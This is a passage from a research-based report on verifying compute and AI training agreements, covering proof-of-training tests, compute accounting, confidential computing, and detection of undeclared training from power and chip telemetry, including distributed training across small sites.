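For example, if the loss is 3.10 on unseen text and 3.02 on the declared text, the memorisation score is 0.08. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the segment containing the text, then gradually decline. Testing that checkpoint gives the verifier a big advantage over an outsider trying to detect a book in the finished model, after most of the memorisation has faded.

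A related test puts an upper limit on the share of the declared data that the developer could have skipped. The verifier measures how much the memorisation score rose for each text during the segment, and finds the level that 10% of unseen texts fall below. If only 2% of the declared texts fall below that level, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of them (2% ÷ 10%).

The researchers tried these tests on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved 18 checkpoints, and simulated several kinds of false record.

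| What was false | What happened |
|---|---|
| Some checkpoints didn't come from training | The memorisation test exposed them using 1% of the data |
| The record joined two separate runs | The weights jumped abruptly, and the model showed no memory of the earlier data |
| One segment included undeclared data | The memorisation test missed it, but the weights changed suspiciously and a re-run confirmed the problem |
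| The developer skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The test for skipped data flagged the segment |

The new tests use only 1.3% as much compute as the training, not counting re-runs. They also require little change to how developers work, since large training runs already save checkpoints.

The GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, while Llama 3.1 405B used nearly six million times as much. In public checkpoints from models with up to 1 billion parameters, the memorisation pattern became clearer as model size increased. It seemed weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less.

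No one has proved that the tests would catch every fake, and Choi and colleagues present them as a first proposal for others to attack. The tests can't detect small additions of data, so they wouldn't show whether a developer had trained on a particular author's book.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand. This gap was modest in 2023 but is now serious. A developer that collects new data in large batches could calculate a new seed for each batch, but that doesn't help when the data change continuously.

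### When an honest re-run doesn't match

Two honest runs with the same data and settings usually end with slightly different weights. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Processors working in parallel don't always finish in the same order, so rounding can differ slightly between runs, and these differences grow over a long run.

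Restarting from a saved checkpoint stops the differences from building up across the whole run. The verifier then measures the remaining error relative to how far the weights moved:

error = distance between declared and re-run weights ÷ average distance moved during the segment

If the weights moved 10 units in both runs and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier can decide how much error to tolerate by repeating an honest segment several times and measuring how much the results vary. In the GPT-2 experiments, undeclared data produced errors that stood out from this normal variation.

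A strict tolerance causes false alarms. If an honest segment fails 0.1% of the time, a verifier who checks 300 segments has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. A looser tolerance gives a dishonest developer more room to cheat. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya (2026) argues that both sides should agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a cheater could blame every failure on a technical fault, or a real fault could wreck a treaty.

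Another option is to force chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that used this method to get identical results from language models on several types of Nvidia GPU. This is easier for inference than for training. In either case the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce the work, which could be difficult if the developer designs its own chips, as Google does. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints closer together until the pieces between them are small enough for the verifier to check.

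### Accounting for the rest of the chips

A perfectly verified training run doesn't show what else a data centre was doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the verifier's job into four parts:

- confirming that the developer did the declared work
- checking that this work complied with the rules
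- ruling out undeclared work in known data centres
- ruling out hidden data centres

A cheater will choose whichever part has the weakest checks, so strong evidence on one can't make up for weak evidence on another.

Compute accounting covers undeclared work in known data centres. It resembles the company-wide ledger that Dean and Larsen proposed, but the verifier tests each declared job by re-running parts of it and uses physical measurements to estimate the total. The simplest version assumes that the developer used its chips efficiently:

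chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 28.5 million chip-hours, which leaves 2.4 million, or 8%, unexplained. In that time, the chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 needed for its pre-training. There is no reason to think Meta trained a second model in that time, but this calculation alone couldn't rule it out.

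Assuming a higher utilisation leaves honest developers with more chip-hours to explain. At 430 trillion operations per second, the top of Meta's reported range, the declared run would account for only 86% of the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers reach the assumed efficiency so that they don't have to explain chip-hours they merely wasted.

The verifier could instead estimate the total number of operations from power meters and other sensors. This is difficult because the power a computation uses varies with the type of work, and chips sometimes repeat a calculation when that is faster than fetching a stored result. A third approach is to check whether each job's pattern of power use fits its description. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to the electric current supplied to a GPU.

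All these methods leave a margin of error. Baker and colleagues think these methods would suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Such a share gets harder to tolerate each year as computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency rise.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer could in principle be sufficient on its own, so the others would act as backups.

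| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Early versions exist but are probably hackable; replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between chips or servers | Possible to add to existing systems, but the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
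| Physical sensors and re-runs | Sensors estimate total activity, and trusted computers repeat samples of declared work | Important technical problems remain; precise results might require millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Usable with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Usable with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
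| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use for other treaties; effectiveness unclear |

The six layers are probably not fully independent. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work depend on people who know about the violation, so a small and closely guarded team could defeat all three at once. The papers announcing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini listed 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and a secret would be hard to keep among that many people. But as AI takes over more research, fewer people will need to know about a violation.

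Network taps and sensors both need people to install and guard them, and secure computers to analyse the results. A tap can also collect too much data to store. At 100 gigabytes per second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to take random samples or process the data immediately.

Most treaty proposals rely first on human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include re-running declared work. Relying first on inspectors seems sensible while the technical methods are unfinished.

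The technical methods have also received little money. In 2024, grants totaled $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a leading proposal for devices that monitor AI chips and could restrict their use.

### Checking a model without seeing it

Shavit proposed protecting the developer's secrets with a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the developer and verifier have both secured and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its training transcript, and later loads the real data and weights into the cluster. The cluster checks that they match the hashes, re-runs some segments of the training, tests whether the model complied with the rules, and releases only the results.

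The verifier supplies and protects the computers so that the developer can't fake the results, while the developer controls what leaves the building to keep the verifier from stealing the model.

Confidential computing is more convenient when the two sides have some trust in the chipmaker. A chip with this feature encrypts the data so that outsiders can't read it, runs only a program that both sides have approved, and signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that Google Cloud, Azure and Tencent already offer confidential virtual machines.

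That may be good enough for a regulator checking a domestic company, but it is much less convincing between hostile states. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of confidential computing and related security hardware. A government might also be able to compel a chipmaker in its own country to weaken the protection.

Cankaya proposes a method that doesn't rely on any chip that both sides have to trust. Network taps would hash the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers, and only the hashes would go to the verifier. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes at random and require the developer to load the matching data into a sealed facility at the developer's site. Each side would have its own computers there to repeat the work, and a result would leave the facility only if both sets got the same result.

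The two sides would still need to inspect some shared equipment together, but it could be as simple as a glass fibre that splits a beam of light. The history of nuclear arms control supports keeping this equipment simple. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, may eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. They can show that a computer did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. They have been far too slow for large training runs so far, and Cankaya therefore treats them as a backup plan until they mature.

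### What researchers built in 2026

Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months and that would cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. These are targets for a design that no one has built. The experiments published in 2026 tested smaller parts of the problem.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that runs a training job and produces a signed record with hashes of the files involved. A verifier can use the record to detect later changes to the files. The prototype handles only image models and models for tabular data. It doesn't re-run the training, so the verifier has to trust the system that made the record.

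Work on network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a device that would capture all data entering and leaving a cluster. The paper does not address whether the declared work obeyed the rules.

Researchers have tested a simpler use of network equipment on real AI chips, limiting the connections between groups of chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that this affects training and inference differently, which could let a verifier block large training runs while allowing a company to serve customers. The engineering company Amodo built a prototype. Such a limit could support a declaration that a data centre did only inference, but it wouldn't confirm how a developer had trained a model.

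There is no public sign that anyone has verified a frontier training run with these methods. A domestic regulator could start with the parts that need no new hardware by requiring developers to fix the data order with a seed, keep their checkpoints and transcripts, and deposit hashes of them as training proceeds. Shavit suggested a similar voluntary scheme and acknowledged that it wouldn't reveal models a company had kept secret. It would still be worth starting soon, because the hashes are only credible as commitments if developers deposit them before the run is over. A regulator that held hashes from 2027 could also check those runs with tests invented years later.

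## Detecting training that was not declared

Deposited hashes can only help a verifier check runs that a developer declares. To find an undeclared run, an inspector has to look for its physical traces, and the electricity supply is one of the better places to look.

### The rhythm of training

When thousands of chips train one model, they usually work in step. Each chip processes its share of a batch of data, then they all pause to exchange results before the next batch. An H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly when it pauses, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI data centres. A site that draws 35 megawatts while its chips calculate might therefore drop to 7 megawatts while they communicate. In Ko and Zhu's (2025) model of data centre power, which they built from published measurements, the cycle repeats about once a second and calculation takes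 up 55% to 80% of it.

Serving customers also makes power use fluctuate, but without a steady rhythm, because the software keeps adding and removing requests.

These cycles are large enough to show up on real grids. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of measurements by the American utility Dominion, which showed a cycle at a data centre that repeated every 2.5 seconds. Engineers at first mistook it for a stability problem.

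### Following a rhythm that drifts

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported finding no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published some that October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

One study simulated a data centre in which one large job used 90% of the AI computing power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The inspector had to tell whether the large job was training or serving customers, using only the readings from a power meter that the operator couldn't alter. The operator controlled everything behind the meter and knew how the detector worked.

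In real training, the time per step varies. Each step ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so one overheating chip can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A detector that looks for a fixed frequency soon loses the signal, so the researchers used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy.

The software cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical level in that frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

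score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

During a training run, the frequency of the strongest fluctuation usually drifts slowly, so a smooth path can follow it and score highly. When the site is serving customers, that frequency jumps, and a path that follows it loses points for each jump.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of simulations without a large training run would exceed it. At that setting, the tracker detected every undisguised run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% of them when the drift was largest. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

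The meter needs to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Two readings per second is a modest requirement for a meter, but official energy statistics record yearly totals, so they can't be used to detect undeclared training.

A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive windows. For each one, they calculated p, roughly the share of simulations without a large training run that scored at least as high, and converted it into a multiplier:

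multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The alarm goes off when the product of all the multipliers exceeds 1,000. A window with a p of 1% has a multiplier of 5, so five of them in a row are enough (5^5 = 3,125). A window with a p of 50% has a multiplier of 0.71, which lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test gave three false alarms.

### How much disguise helps

Operators may try to disguise their training. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, for a total of 46 settings. In 43 of them, the tracker still detected training in at least 95% of five-minute windows.

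The strongest disguise hid training in 73% of windows but was much less effective over longer periods. The combined test caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection even with longer monitoring.

Disguising training also made it less efficient. In a small-scale experiment, the strongest disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same loss. Another required 267% more, and within six hours the test detected every run that used it.

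It is unclear whether these overheads would be similar for a frontier model. The experiment used a 30-million-parameter model trained on 400 million tokens, which took about 7 × 10^16 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took around 500 million times as much compute. Even if the 93% overhead holds at that scale, algorithmic efficiency rising 2.8-fold a year would offset it in about eight months.

### What a power meter can't tell

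The study's main weakness is that all the power readings were synthetic. Ko and Zhu couldn't test their model quantitatively against real facilities because companies keep those measurements private. Kimpson and colleagues had to create their own model of the power used to serve customers, and they haven't checked it against real readings. The false-alarm rate depends on that model, so an inspector would need to recalibrate the detector at each site.

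Other loads can have a rhythm like that of training. The researchers simulated five, including a non-AI calculation with a regular cycle, a power controller and customer requests that arrived at regular intervals. Their detectors classified each as training at least 97% of the time. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask questions but does not prove a violation.

The method works only for training that synchronizes the chips at roughly the expected pace. It is most useful at a site that the operator has declared is used only to serve customers. If a company openly trains models there, the inspector already expects a rhythm and has to work out whether it comes from a permitted run.

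Equipment that protects the grid can also weaken the signal. EasyRider, for example, spreads sudden changes in power over tens of seconds before they reach the grid. At a site with such equipment, the inspector would need a meter between it and the chips.

A meter also records total energy, but the energy needed per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements of A100 chips to calculate the largest amount of hidden computation that an energy total couldn't rule out:

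hidden operations = energy that honest work might explain but didn't use ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

With a meter alone, the limit on undeclared computation was 116% of the machine's capacity, so the energy total ruled out almost nothing. The figure can exceed 100% because the researchers measured capacity in the declared number format, and chips can calculate faster in some other formats. With the most access they considered, including the ability to re-run declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. For the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B over 78 days, 5.9% of peak capacity would be about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

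### Measuring at the chip

Sensors at the chip can collect much more detail than a meter for a whole building. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before.

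*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia's chips already make, such as power, temperature and memory use. Reading them once a second was enough to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU.

| Measurement | Main result | Hardest disguise tested | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power meter (simulated) | Detects 96–100% of undisguised runs | Detects 27% of five-minute windows, but 87% of runs within a day | A trusted meter on the site's supply |
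| Current probe | 97% accuracy | Detects 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Physical access to the chips, and probably a continuous presence on site |
| On-chip counters | 98.2% accuracy | Detects 43–87% | Readings that the operator can't falsify |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because accuracy also counts mistakes about work that isn't training. The two chip-level studies used real hardware, which makes their results more convincing than the simulation's, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip.

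Whether an inspector can trust on-chip counters depends on who controls the machine. A cloud company can use them to monitor a customer, because the customer doesn't control the hardware or the software that manages it. A regulator can't rely on them when the suspect owns the chips, at least until chips have tamper-resistant counters. An external probe avoids this problem.

False alarms are also a problem. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of about 3%. If 100 chips out of 10,000 were secretly training, checking every chip once would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others. An inspector could reduce false alarms by looking for groups of chips that all appear to be training. The detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once.

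A newer approach, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, can detect undeclared training without having to recognise it as training. The inspector records a chip's current while it does the work the operator has declared, then flags any current that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, the method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so here too the inspector would probably have to wait for alarms from many chips at once.

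The monitor depends on an accurate reference recording. With one flawed recording, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so the inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The study recommends that inspectors watch the recording being made, repeat it on different days, and regularly test the monitor with known training.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers may also divide a run between sites. If a few large campuses train one model in step, their power use should rise and fall together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose an index that grid operators could calculate from the readings they already collect. For N sites with equal fluctuations and the same correlation between every pair, it is:

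index = (1 + (N − 1) × correlation) ÷ N

For three sites, the index is 0.33 if their power use is unrelated and 1 if it is perfectly synchronised. The index worked well on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. But the researchers assumed that synchronised episodes last 10 to 30 seconds, and they used only one reading per second. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a meter with that reading rate missed most training.

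Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models sites with the computing power of at most 16 H100s, which would need about 23 kilowatts. The strictest treaty proposal that Rahman found would not require sites that small to register.

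Rahman assumed that the developer had ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and up to two years to train, while the authorities actively looked for it. A simulator based on published experiments gave the cheapest hardware for reaching three thresholds:

| Threshold | Rule that uses it | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
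| 10^24 FLOP | Proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while each site stayed too small to require monitoring. This seems convincing for the smaller runs, but the $3.8 billion option looks like poor value because it would produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. California has no routine way to check a company's compute, so a company wouldn't need thousands of hidden sites to evade SB 53. The result matters more for a future treaty with real monitoring than for SB 53.

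The estimates for large runs are also uncertain. The biggest run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. The model assumes that the developer has enough good data and that a treaty has slowed AI progress, so that a two-year run isn't obsolete before it finishes. Rahman says that a six-month limit wouldn't change the overall conclusion. But it would probably raise the hardware cost at least fourfold, because the cheapest options only just reach the two higher thresholds in two years.

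Spreading a run across many sites also makes it easier to detect in other ways. Reaching 10^25 FLOP this way costs about three times as much as using a single site, and buying the extra hardware leaves more records. Hundreds of sites also need more staff, any of whom could report the project. Rahman therefore recommends chip registries with location checks, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, but considers monitoring internet traffic almost useless. Rahman would also require sites to register if their chips together have more memory than 16 H100s, which would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half.

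*How to Catch a GPU* also finds that tracking new chips from the factory remains practical as dangerous runs get smaller, while searching for hidden sites becomes infeasible. But tracking new chips does not cover those already sold. Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner, far more than the 544 chips needed for the 34-site run in Rahman's model.
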